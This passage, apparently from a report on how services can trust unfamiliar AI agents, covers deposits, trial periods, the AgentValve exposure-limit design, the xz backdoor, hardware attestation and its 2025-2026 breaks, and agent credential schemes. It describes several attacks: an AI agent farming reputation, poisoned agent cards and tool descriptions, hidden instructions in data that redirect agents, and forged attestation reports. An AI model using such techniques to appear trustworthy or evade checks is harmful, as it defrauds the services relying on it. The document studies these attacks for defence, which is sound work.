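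Another proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8033, hands questions to a council of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which members stake money and answer through a procedure called commit-reveal. Each member first publishes a hash of its answer and reveals the answer later, so members can't copy each other. An attacker could try to buy enough seats to control the verdict, so the council's stakes have to be large compared with the deposits it rules on. Of thirteen Ethereum standards that directly concern AI agents, Xia and colleagues found only two in final form.

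The designers of a deposit system must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. Giving it to the customer creates a reason to invent complaints. Destroying the money removes that reason, but an honest victim then gets nothing back. A marketplace could instead employ people to settle disputes, but then everyone has to trust the marketplace.

### A trial with little at stake

The hotel could also let the newcomer book one cheap room without a deposit and offer better ones if the guest arrives. The hotel loses money if the guest doesn't arrive, and if an attacker can make new keys freely, that loss has no limit, because a thousand keys can each claim a trial room. The hotel could allow only three trial rooms a night, but then an attacker could take all three every night and leave none for honest newcomers.

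A trial works well against cheats who are careless or in a hurry. Suppose 900 of 1,000 newcomers are honest, 90 would steal at the first chance, and 10 would behave well until the stakes are high. The trial removes the 90, which cuts the share of cheats from 10% to 1.1%, but the hotel now trusts the remaining 10 with its best rooms. A longer trial doesn't help against them as long as they behave exactly as an honest agent would.

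Something very like this happened to xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs the attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and went on to do useful work. The library's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer with little time and long-term mental health problems.

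In April 2022, senders with new names began to complain on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Over the next two months, they urged Collin to hand over the project. Many of their email addresses have never appeared anywhere else online, and Cox thinks the senders were probably fakes created to give Jia Tan more control, which would make their emails a small Sybil attack on a tired maintainer. By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could change the library's code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

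The attack itself began in February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch, when Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. On affected systems, it would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Development versions of Debian and Fedora already included it when Andres Freund, a software developer, found it about five weeks later. Freund had not suspected Jia Tan. His first clues were remote logins that used too much processor time and errors from a program that checks memory use (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

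By any reasonable standard, Jia Tan had passed the trial. The patches from 2021 and 2022 seem harmless even in hindsight, so a closer look at them would have found nothing. The record showed that Jia Tan could maintain the library, and said very little about what Jia Tan would do once able to publish releases to a large number of computers. A rule that somebody else must check every release would have made the attack harder, whoever the contributor was. (Part of the attack was in the release package but not in the public source code, a mismatch that evidence from the build system can expose.)

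The xz attacker had to work for over two years on one target. AI agents may make such a long effort much easier. In February 2026, the security company Socket drew attention to an AI agent called Kai Gritun that was contributing to well-known open-source projects. Socket called this "reputation farming", according to longform.social, because the agent seemed to be generating activity to look trustworthy. The contributions were harmless and passed human review, and nobody has shown that the agent's operator meant any harm. But an attacker could run a hundred such agents and wait to see which gained access to something valuable, earning a normal income in the meantime if the trial work is paid.

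### AgentValve limits the loss

*AgentValve*, an October 2026 design by Zhang, Luo and Kate, limits how much money honest buyers can lose to dishonest providers at any one time, without trying to find out who is honest. It uses the flow limit, under which an attacker's identities together can receive no more trust than honest agents extend to them. A program on a blockchain keeps the accounts.

Every link in the network has a capacity, a sum of money up to which one agent trusts another. At the start, a few trust roots, which the design assumes to be honest, receive links of fixed capacity to selected agents. After that, the system works as follows:

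1. **Joining.** A new provider pays a fee that it never gets back, and receives a link of the same size from a trust root. The root doesn't examine the provider, but it has a budget for such links.
2. **Finding a route.** A buyer looks for paths of links that lead to the provider and can together carry the payment. A new buyer has no links yet, so its first payment can go through a trust root.
3. **Paying.** The program checks the route. It then transfers the money and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link along the way, so no other payment can rely on that capacity.
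4. **Reporting.** If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the provider, as large as the payment. If the buyer reports a failure, the reserved capacity is gone for good. A neutral report, or no report before the deadline, releases the capacity without adding a link.

Take a new translation agent that pays a joining fee of 20 euros. A hotel that is also new to the network buys a 5-euro translation from it, and is satisfied. A café that already has a link of 8 euros to the hotel then pays the translator 4 euros and gets nothing. The available capacity changes like this:

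| Event | Root → translator | Hotel → translator | Café → hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator pays the fee | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Hotel pays 5 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Hotel reports success | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Café pays 4 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Café reports failure | 20 | 1 | 4 |

After the report, the capacity can no longer return, even though the last two rows look alike. The café now trusts the hotel less because the hotel's link led it to a bad translator. The café doesn't get its 4 euros back because the program reserved capacity, not money.

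The rules also limit an attacker that behaves well for a while before cheating. Honest agents' links to the attacker can come only from the initial allocation, joining fees, and payments that honest buyers were happy with. If the attacker received nothing at the start, paid 20 euros to join and then earned 1,000 euros from satisfied customers, it can take at most 1,020 euros at once. An attacker that joins and cheats immediately can take no more than the fee.

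### What AgentValve's tests and proofs cover

Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from six months of Ethereum payments. They treated parts of it as controlled by an attacker and added up to 10,000 fake identities there. The possible loss stayed at the limit set by the links from honest agents. Under two simple rules, one that counted positive reports and one that added up their value, 10,000 fake identities multiplied the possible loss by 10,000. This confirms that the program matches the mathematics, but it wasn't tested against real fraudsters, and the two rules were easy to outperform.

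Malicious buyers are a separate danger, because they could report failures falsely to destroy links between honest agents. To reach those links, a buyer first needs a link of its own into the honest part of the network, and it can get one only by paying an honest provider and reporting success. (It can also make a first payment through a trust root, but a false report then destroys no more capacity than it paid.) Each false report uses up that link too. If a path can have at most H links, at least one of them leads in from the attacker's side, so

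capacity destroyed between honest agents ≤ (H − 1) × money paid to honest agents.

With H at 6, a buyer who has paid honest providers 100 euros can destroy at most 500 euros of capacity. The damage reached this limit in a network built as the worst case. With H at 8, the damage in the network built from Ethereum payments averaged 3.6 times the money paid, well below the limit of 7 times. The attack may cost less than the formula implies, because the buyer receives services for its money, and the link created by a payment remains even if the provider refunds it.

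Shorter paths reduce this damage but also block more honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments in the Ethereum network, none larger than the median link of about 12 dollars:

| Most links per path | Most paths per payment | Payments accepted | Most capacity destroyed per euro paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13% | 1 euro |
| 6 | 4 | 41% | 5 euros |
| 10 | 8 | 50% | 9 euros |

Even with the loosest limits, the system rejected half the payments. Most of the rejected payments would have failed under any limits because the network had too little capacity. In a simulated network with 8,192 agents and many more links, the loosest limits let every payment through. The protection is therefore hardest to use when a market is young and most members are strangers.

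Approving a payment over a single direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents in blockchain fees, and the buyer's report adds between 1 and 7 cents. A payment over eight separate paths of eight links would cost between $0.67 and $3.35 at the same prices. These fees are reasonable for a $12 purchase but too high for purchases of a few cents. In the Ethereum data, 87% of payments went to someone the payer had paid before, so most payments could use a cheap direct link once the network was running.

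The guarantee holds only if the trust roots are honest. A dishonest root could pay its own fake providers, report success each time and so build links of any size to them. New buyers whose first payments went through that root would have no real limit on their losses.

It also depends on buyers who notice failures and report them truthfully before the deadline. If a buyer discovers a fraud a month later, they have already reported success or nothing at all, and the attacker can use the same capacity again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits the loss at any one moment, not the total over time. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice fraud, but it would also tie up capacity for longer. Malicious buyers could keep capacity tied up by repeatedly reserving a route and letting the deadline pass.

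AgentValve also assumes that a buyer can lose no more than the price of the service. This holds for a translation that never arrives, but not for software that does harm. The backdoored xz releases were free, and a 5-euro add-on that steals a hotel's passwords can cost the hotel far more than 5 euros. The hotel has to limit that kind of harm by restricting what the newcomer's work can access, for example by running the add-on where it can't read any passwords.

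### Comparing and combining the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs from outside | What it costs an honest newcomer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Someone the verifier already trusts, or an issuer that checks people | Finding a sponsor, or proving to be a unique person | Careless sponsors; bought or borrowed credentials |
| Deposit | A judge that both sides accept, and a shared count of open deals | Money tied up, and sometimes lost through a wrong verdict | Misconduct that nobody can prove |
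| Trial | Someone willing to bear the first losses | Small jobs and slow growth | Attackers who can wait |
| Exposure limit | Honest trust roots, and buyers who notice and report failures | A joining fee, and refused payments | Repeated losses over time; harm greater than the price |

The hotel can combine these remedies. With personhood credentials, it could offer one trial room to each person instead of one to each key. If an attacker has to buy a credential for 30 dollars, stealing a single trial room worth 25 dollars loses money. But the attacker can use the same credential at a hundred hotels, each of which sees a different pseudonym, so the credential costs only 30 cents per room. To prevent this, the hotels would have to link the hundred pseudonyms to one person, and personhood credentials are designed to make that impossible.

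## What can a statement from the hardware or the build system add?

Sponsors, deposits and trial bookings help a hotel deal with an agent that has no history. The hotel could instead ask for evidence about the agent's software. If other hotels have dealt with the same booking program for years without trouble, the hotel has more reason to trust a new agent that can prove it runs exactly that program, even if the agent's key is a minute old. The evidence has to come from the processor that loaded the software or the system that built it, because an operator can claim to run anything.

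### A report signed by the processor

Hardware attestation is a statement of which software a machine has loaded, signed with a key in a chip. It usually covers a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the processor encrypts and isolates from all other software, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

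Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide how to treat the attester. Here the hotel is the relying party, and it can act as its own verifier or leave that work to a specialist. A typical exchange runs like this:

1. **Measurement.** As the protected environment starts, the machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running value, mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(softwareᵢ)). If anyone changes, adds or reorders a piece, the final value m comes out different.
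2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a fresh random number N.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs m, N and the agent's public key with its attestation key.
4. **Origin.** The verifier checks the signature and follows the chip's certificate to the manufacturer. By issuing the certificate, the manufacturer vouches that the private key exists only inside a genuine chip.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks N and compares m with reference values, the known hashes of approved software.
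6. **Decision.** The hotel applies its own rules to the result.

If the verifier is a separate company, the agent can get a signed result from it and show that result to many hotels, like a passport. Alternatively, each hotel can send the agent's evidence to the verifier, as an employer does for a background check. Reusing a signed result saves work, but the machine may have changed since the verifier issued it.

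A successful check is evidence that the machine "was launched with the approved software state", as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) puts it. The random number proves that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine may have taken the measurements long before signing them. If an attacker hijacks the program after it starts, the measurement m can stay the same.

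### Which parts of an agent stay fixed?

| Part of the agent | Can the machine measure it? | What can change while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes, when it loads | Nothing, until an update, which needs a new reference value |
| Model weights | Yes, if they are on the same machine | Nothing, until somebody replaces the model |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Yes, as a text file | The text stays the same, but an injected instruction can override it |
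| Memory files | Yes, but nobody has a reference value for them | The agent rewrites them as it works |
| Messages, web pages, tool results | Not in advance | Everything |

Many agents send their prompts to a commercial model over the internet. For these agents, the measurement covers the program that sends the prompts but does not show which weights produce the answers. An operator can also restore an old copy of the memory files, and preventing that takes extra tools, such as counters and sealed files.

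Even complete measurements would not make an agent predictable. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

The hotel also needs to know what software a hash stands for. If the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, outsiders can check the reference value themselves. A company that keeps its code secret can't offer this check, so *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that such a company build and audit its software inside protected environments, which then certify a stated property of the software without revealing the code. The hotel still has to trust that the audit tested for the right property.

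### Certificates for running processes

Some organisations already use a lighter method internally. SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A new process starts without any password or key and requests an identity from SPIRE. SPIRE gets details about the process from the machine, such as which container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) it belongs to. If these details match an entry that the administrators have made, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate. A thousand copies of an agent can each get one without anybody enrolling them individually, and a stolen certificate is useful only briefly.

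An IETF working group called WIMSE is developing standards for the same task across several clouds. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and rated only WIMSE/SPIFFE ready for production. They add that it covers identity but not permission, and that it authenticates the container but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

The certificate is also of limited use to strangers. The agent's operator runs the authority that issues it, and the operator's own software does the check beforehand. A hotel with no reason to trust the operator therefore gets only the operator's own claim.

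### Where an agent card came from

A process can have a valid SPIFFE identity and still present a false description of itself. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) shows how this can happen with A2A's agent cards. A developer writes the card, an automated system builds it, and it sits in storage until other agents read it. Someone who breaks into the storage can replace the card with one that redirects traffic or contains poisoned tool descriptions. SPIRE would still approve the process, because it doesn't check the card.

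Red Hat's remedy, which is still experimental, uses Sigstore, a public signing service:

1. GitHub confirms which automated build script is running.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that ties a new signing key to that script.
3. The script signs the card together with a record of the source repository and the exact version of the code.
4. A public log that nobody can rewrite records the signature, and the script discards the private key.

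The record in step 3 is called build provenance. The receiver's software checks that the card came from the expected repository and build script. Developers have no long-lived key to lose, and an auditor can look up every signature in the log.

Provenance would have made the xz attack harder. If Linux distributions had accepted only packages that an automated script had built from the public source, Jia Tan would have had to put the whole backdoor in that source, where other developers could read it. But Jia Tan had permission to change the source, so a backdoored release could still have had a genuine provenance record.

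Red Hat acknowledges that neither SPIRE nor Sigstore shows whether an agent has the skills its card claims. A more immediate weakness is that, even in strict mode, the software accepts cards with no Sigstore signature so that older agents keep working. An attacker who can replace a signed card can therefore substitute an unsigned one and pass the Sigstore check. Keeping a record of which agents have presented signed cards before would close most of this gap.

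### From training data to output

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes similar records for the model itself. Each record contains a hash of the one before:

- The first record summarises the training documents in a single hash, from which the provider can later prove that a given document was included.
- The second contains a hash of the weights.
- An optional record covers a compressed version of the model and states how far each layer differs from the original. Sharif includes it because an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well in full and badly once compressed.
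- The deployment record ties a signing key to the weights on a particular server, and has a field for a hardware attestation.
- With that key, the server signs every answer, along with hashes of the request and the weights.

A hotel's agent could then trace an answer back to the training data, but it would mostly be relying on the provider. All of the signatures depend on the provider's root key except the hardware attestation, which a chip signs. A dishonest provider could sign a record for one model and answer with a cheaper one. The link to the training data is weaker still, because the second record only refers to the first, and nothing in the chain proves that the provider trained on those documents and no others. The draft contains no tests, and its expiry date was 2 October 2026.

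### InterSAGE's mutual attestation

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, put several kinds of evidence on one card. A central registry signs an identity card for each agent, which ties the agent's key to its developer, a hash of its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. When agent A contacts agent B, the modules that hold their private keys do the following:

1. A's module checks both cards with the registry.
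2. It generates a random number, signs it, and sends the number and signature to B's module.
3. B's module checks the signature, then generates and signs a random number of its own and sends that back.
4. A's module checks B's signature. The session gets only permissions that both cards contain, and B's own policy can narrow them further.

Zou and colleagues call this mutual attestation, but the exchange doesn't measure any software. The registry checks the code hash when it issues the card, so an agent that changed its code later and kept its key would still pass. Keeping the key in a TEE is optional.

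The exchange as published also looks insecure. Each side signs a number it chose itself, whereas in ordinary challenge and response each side signs a number the other chose. Someone who recorded B's reply to another agent could send it to A, and A could not tell from the signature that it was old. The numbers are supposed to expire after 60 seconds, but the signature doesn't cover a time. The two modules also compute a "shared secret" from the two numbers and the two signatures. All four have crossed the network, so an eavesdropper could compute the secret too, unless another protocol encrypts the exchange. Both faults are easy to fix. Each side could sign both numbers and both names, and a standard key exchange could supply the secret.

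Zou and colleagues evaluate InterSAGE's security only by argument, leaving benchmarks and detailed proofs to later publications. They assume that the registry is honest and that key modules never leak a key or sign without authorisation, and they exclude prompt injection that misuses permissions the agent has. They also compare InterSAGE with three rivals, including Prakash's AIP, in four hypothetical failures, and rate their own design at least as highly as the others in each. Because they missed the problems with the random numbers, their argument is weak evidence that the design is secure.

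### The attacks of 2025

Hardware attestation depends on the attestation key staying inside the chip. In 2025 two groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break its protection cheaply:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
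| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with older memory (DDR4) | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with newer memory (DDR5) | Intel attestation keys; a program's signing key on AMD |

In each attack, a small circuit board sits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that data-centre maintenance staff, for example, could install one. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. A machine's owner already has both physical access and control of the operating system.

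The attacks all work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, which lets them protect large amounts of memory quickly. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and old encrypted data remains valid if somebody puts it back.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used an Intel key extracted from a machine that Intel's system listed as fully up to date. With it, they could sign an attestation report about any software they liked while the real program ran with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia chip's attestation from another computer as their own. A hotel that followed the six steps above would still find a valid signature, a genuine certificate and the right measurement.

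An attacker could also use one stolen key to vouch for any number of fake agents. Intel's certificate ties the key to a particular chip, so once the hotel noticed the problem, it could limit how many agents it accepts per chip or block the compromised chip.

Chuang and colleagues point out that the manufacturers expected these processors to run in guarded data centres, but some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid attestation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of one such project, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. An unknown agent running on its operator's own server poses the same risk, because the operator has both a motive to cheat and physical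 access to the machine.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised relying parties to check how well a machine is physically protected. It also noted that a setting on newer processors gives some protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

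### What has changed since

The attacks have improved. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a small device that makes the memory discard new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The device runs at full speed, takes minutes to install and lets an attacker forge TDX attestation reports.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no extra hardware. Whoever runs the server can use software to redirect the processor's memory traffic during start-up and then forge valid reports. By November there was a second attack, Skyfall, which also exposes data in machines protected by SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

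Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden also found that a client can check a genuine server's attestation and still send its encrypted data to a compromised machine elsewhere (SC Media, *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). This can happen without anyone breaking a chip at the moment of the connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the problem.

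The main defence against physical attacks has been to prove where a machine is. Each of these processors has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. Google now has a public registry where a verifier can look up a TDX machine's identifier to see whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for Ethereum, has added this lookup to its verification software. Before that, as the Ritual engineer pointed out, anyone could run Google's published start-up software in a basement and produce an attestation that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

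Other designs would let any organisation vouch for its machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel announced on Intel's forum that the company has begun to release tools for it, though the first version only extracts the identifiers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors with ordinary certificates. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. An earlier design, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), relies on a second security chip, which by Sakurai's account takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its own signed report.

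Proof of location makes physical attacks much less likely, because a stranger can't bring a circuit board into Google's data centre. It doesn't help if the data centre's operator is the attacker, as in Mior. *Attestable Audit* therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side. The hotel then trusts the chip maker to keep keys safe and the cloud company to guard the building, although these processors were originally designed to make trust in the cloud company unnecessary.

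### Borrowing the reputation of known code

For a hotel that accepts those two companies, attestation helps with strangers. An agent with a new key can start with the record of every other copy of the same program. Its operator needs a suitable rented machine, but no sponsor or deposit. If the weights are on that machine too, the operator can't secretly replace the model while keeping its reputation.

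The borrowed record belongs to the code, though, and much of the harm an agent does comes from its inputs. An approved booking program will reserve fifty rooms and abandon them if its operator tells it to. Its record comes from earlier users, who may have had better intentions. Attackers can also run the same program privately, search for a web page or message that makes it misbehave, and then use it against every copy.

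Attestation is therefore most useful for ordinary code that enforces a rule. The hotel can predict little about a language model's next action from a hash of the model. But suppose a gate like AgentCap's sits between the model and the outside world and blocks a second booking until the first is paid for. People can read and test such a gate, and a measurement can show that the operator hasn't removed it. The hotel could then accept bookings from a model it knows nothing about, because the gate would apply the payment rule to whatever the model produced.

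## Who should issue agent credentials, and what does that cost in openness and privacy?

A hotel that relies on hardware attestation has to trust a chip maker and usually a cloud company. Other credentials also depend on an issuer, and several groups want to issue them for AI agents. Companies would issue credentials to their own agents, much as they do to their staff. Payment networks and website operators would keep lists of the agents they admit. Supporters of decentralised identity would let any organisation issue credentials and let verifiers decide which to accept. The choice of issuer affects which agents can gain access and who can track a person across services.

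### Company credentials for company agents

NIST started with agents that companies run for themselves. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The case for starting there is that a company controls both the agents and the systems they use. It can give each agent its own identifier, limit its permissions and cancel them when the job ends. It can also use standards it already uses elsewhere, such as OAuth to manage permissions and SPIFFE to identify running programs.

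The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST now plans a demonstration project. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the public comments to argue that companies are repeating old mistakes, with users giving agents their own passwords and developers giving them long-lived API keys. NIST recommends short-lived, narrow credentials tied to the user or system that runs the agent. It also warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. In September, NIST completed its guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026), and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

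This is sound advice for a company's own agents, but it doesn't help the hotel much. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. NIST also concedes that consumers' agents are harder to manage, because a company has little control over them and may not be able to tell them from people. In a comment on the August post, the company Hushmesh objected that outsiders who accept another company's agent also rely on that company's staff, infrastructure and key management. These dependencies add up when agents from several companies work together. Hushmesh is developing an alternative, but its objection is fair because the hotel can't inspect any of these things.

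The US government also had no unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### The program or the running copy?

Booth and colleagues also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its current task. SpruceID, an identity company, would make the identity permanent and tie it to an organisation, but grant permissions only for the duration of a task. Under this approach, it is still unclear what the permanent identity would belong to.

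The IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this at a joint session in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that people have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. Under OAuth, a platform registers with a service once and receives a client identifier. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* that an AI platform may run a separate agent for each user session or task, but the service receives the same identifier for all of them.

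McGuinness, in *Client instances are actors not new clients*, gives the example of a planning agent that copies out customer records using a valid token, delegation and proof of key possession. The client identifier names the program, but not the process that took the records or the agent that started it. McGuinness would keep the program's identifier and name the running copy separately as the actor. The company could then stop one hijacked copy without shutting out every other customer's agent.

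The hotel needs the longer-lasting name too, because a copy that exists for ten minutes can't build up a useful record.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft whose co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, gives the platform a larger role. The platform signs a statement that names one running agent, using an identifier that it never reassigns. A service configures its server once to trust the platform, and the server then doesn't reject an agent just because it is new. An administrator therefore doesn't have to approve thousands of agents one by one. But a developer who runs an agent independently has to persuade each service to trust another platform. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so a traveller's grant would need a separate mechanism.

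The groups have not settled on one architecture. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two other proposals, both independently named AAuth. One extends OAuth, and the other now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. In September the OAuth group began a series of meetings on whether its old assumptions still hold, according to *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026).

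### Federation between companies

In a federation, organisations recognise each other's trust roots, so each can check credentials that another has issued. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a federation with no authority above its members. If a hotel and a travel agency both joined, it would work like this:

1. The hotel and the agency exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities.
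2. The agency's authority signs a certificate for its booking agent. The certificate contains a hash of the agent's public key, the agency's name, the agent's role and a validity period.
3. The agent signs its request and attaches the certificate.
4. The hotel checks both signatures, the validity period and its own list of revoked agents and partners. It also checks that the agency's authority has vouched only for the agency's own agents.
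5. The hotel applies its own rules to what the agent wants to do, and records any permitted action in a signed log.

The restriction in step 4 limits the damage from a stolen authority key. A thief who has the agency's key can create any number of false agency agents, but none that appear to belong to the trade association.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes putting the issuer in the agent's name, as in agent://agency.example/booking/…, so that a verifier knows whose key to fetch. Rodriguez compares the issuer to a country that issues passports. Trusting an issuer doesn't automatically mean trusting everyone that issuer trusts. If a hotel accepts a travel agency and the agency accepts a tour operator, the hotel still has to decide for itself whether to accept the tour operator.

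This caution makes large federations laborious. Eight organisations that all recognise each other need 28 pairwise agreements, and 10,000 would need about 50 million. A central body could reduce that to one agreement per member, but it would decide who could join. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that when agents from two organisations meet, the organisations generally have no prior agreement covering the interaction. Federation without a central body therefore suits business partners better than strangers.

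### What the ATI simulation tested

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with five agents each, and used two of the organisations for the security tests. They ran most of 14 attacks 75 times at each stage, with five models, five wordings and three repetitions, adding one group of checks at a time. The results for seven of the attacks were:

| Attack | Stopped before the relevant check | Stopped after it |
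|---|---|---|
| An outsider has no key | 20% | 100% |
| An authority outside the federation signed the certificate | 56% | 100% |
| A member vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| A partner that the others have revoked sends harmful content | 37% | 93% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 16% | 71% |
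| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% (no check targets this) |

Many attacks failed even without a check because the model refused to cooperate. With the checks, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% overall, and from 40% to 80% for the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain measured at every stage. The agents completed normal tasks about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

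The results are much weaker evidence about federation than about checks at one organisation's entrance. All eight organisations ran inside a single program, which checked the certificate where a request first entered. When the request moved on to another organisation, the only entry check was whether that partner had been revoked. The revocation test also assumed that somebody had already discovered that the partner was compromised, and this discovery may be the hardest part in practice.

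The published software has a feature that matters more to a hotel, which could use it to check which model, tools and standing instructions a caller's agent is running. But Nguyen and Husain's results come from the simulation, not the software. The check also relies on a report from the caller's own machine, which a dishonest operator could forge.

ATI's rules would also need to change before a hotel could take bookings from outside agents. Making a booking means writing to the hotel's records, and the rules let outside agents read an organisation's records but never write to them.

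### KYA-OS and credentials without a central issuer

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) wants verifiers to be able to check agents without any earlier agreement. Its *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents the Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS), a framework that Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, donated in March 2026 under the name MCP-I. An agent has a decentralized identifier (DID) as its name and carries verifiable credentials that state who delegated what to it. DIF's director, Grace Rachmany, argues that centralised identity systems "break down" when agents work across organisations.

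KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. An agent can reach the lowest with ordinary logins and JWTs, so an agent that claims to support KYA-OS may not use decentralised credentials. The middle level requires DIDs, delegation by credential and a way to revoke that delegation. The highest adds management of the agent's whole life cycle and permanent audit records.

Early demonstrations in which agents bought goods for consumers show that the parts can work together, but not that merchants such as hotels will accept credentials from issuers they have never heard of. With thousands of issuers to judge, most would probably use someone else's list of reputable ones, and the keeper of that list would have much of the power that decentralisation was meant to remove.

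Some communities prefer the simpler rule of banning agents. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that Vouched presented MCP-I to a W3C community group. The minutes also report that the group was enforcing a ban on non-human agents on its mailing list, so that every message would come from an identifiable individual.

### Lists of admitted agents, and who is left off

Website operators have a good claim to choose which agents they admit, because they pay for the traffic. The work of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group on signatures for automated visitors includes a draft by Meunier and Major. According to minutes of the group's November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), Martin Thomson said the purpose was to let sites offer better service to bots with a good reputation. A site that can recognise helpful agents can admit them and still block harmful ones.

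Payment networks can add their own vetting. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*, and Cloudflare already checks registered shopping agents for merchants. Visa has experience with disputed card payments and a reason to keep fraudulent agents out. Forkast also describes a discussion draft in which Senator Warner suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, run a registry of trusted agents. A public registry could be easier than a private one to hold to published rules and an appeals process, but it might be slower to admit new developers.

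Other organisations are offering themselves as sources of trust, including GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, and FIDO, whose standards let people log in without passwords (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*).

Two participants in the Web Bot Auth meeting worried about where such lists could lead. Eric Rescorla said that the internet is for users and that he didn't want to kill anonymous browsing. He wanted the group to protect sites from bots that generate heavy traffic without having to distinguish between bots. Daniel Gillmor raised the risk to the wider ecosystem, giving the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, which tests products. A shop that recognised such a bot by its signature could block it to avoid an unfavourable comparison.

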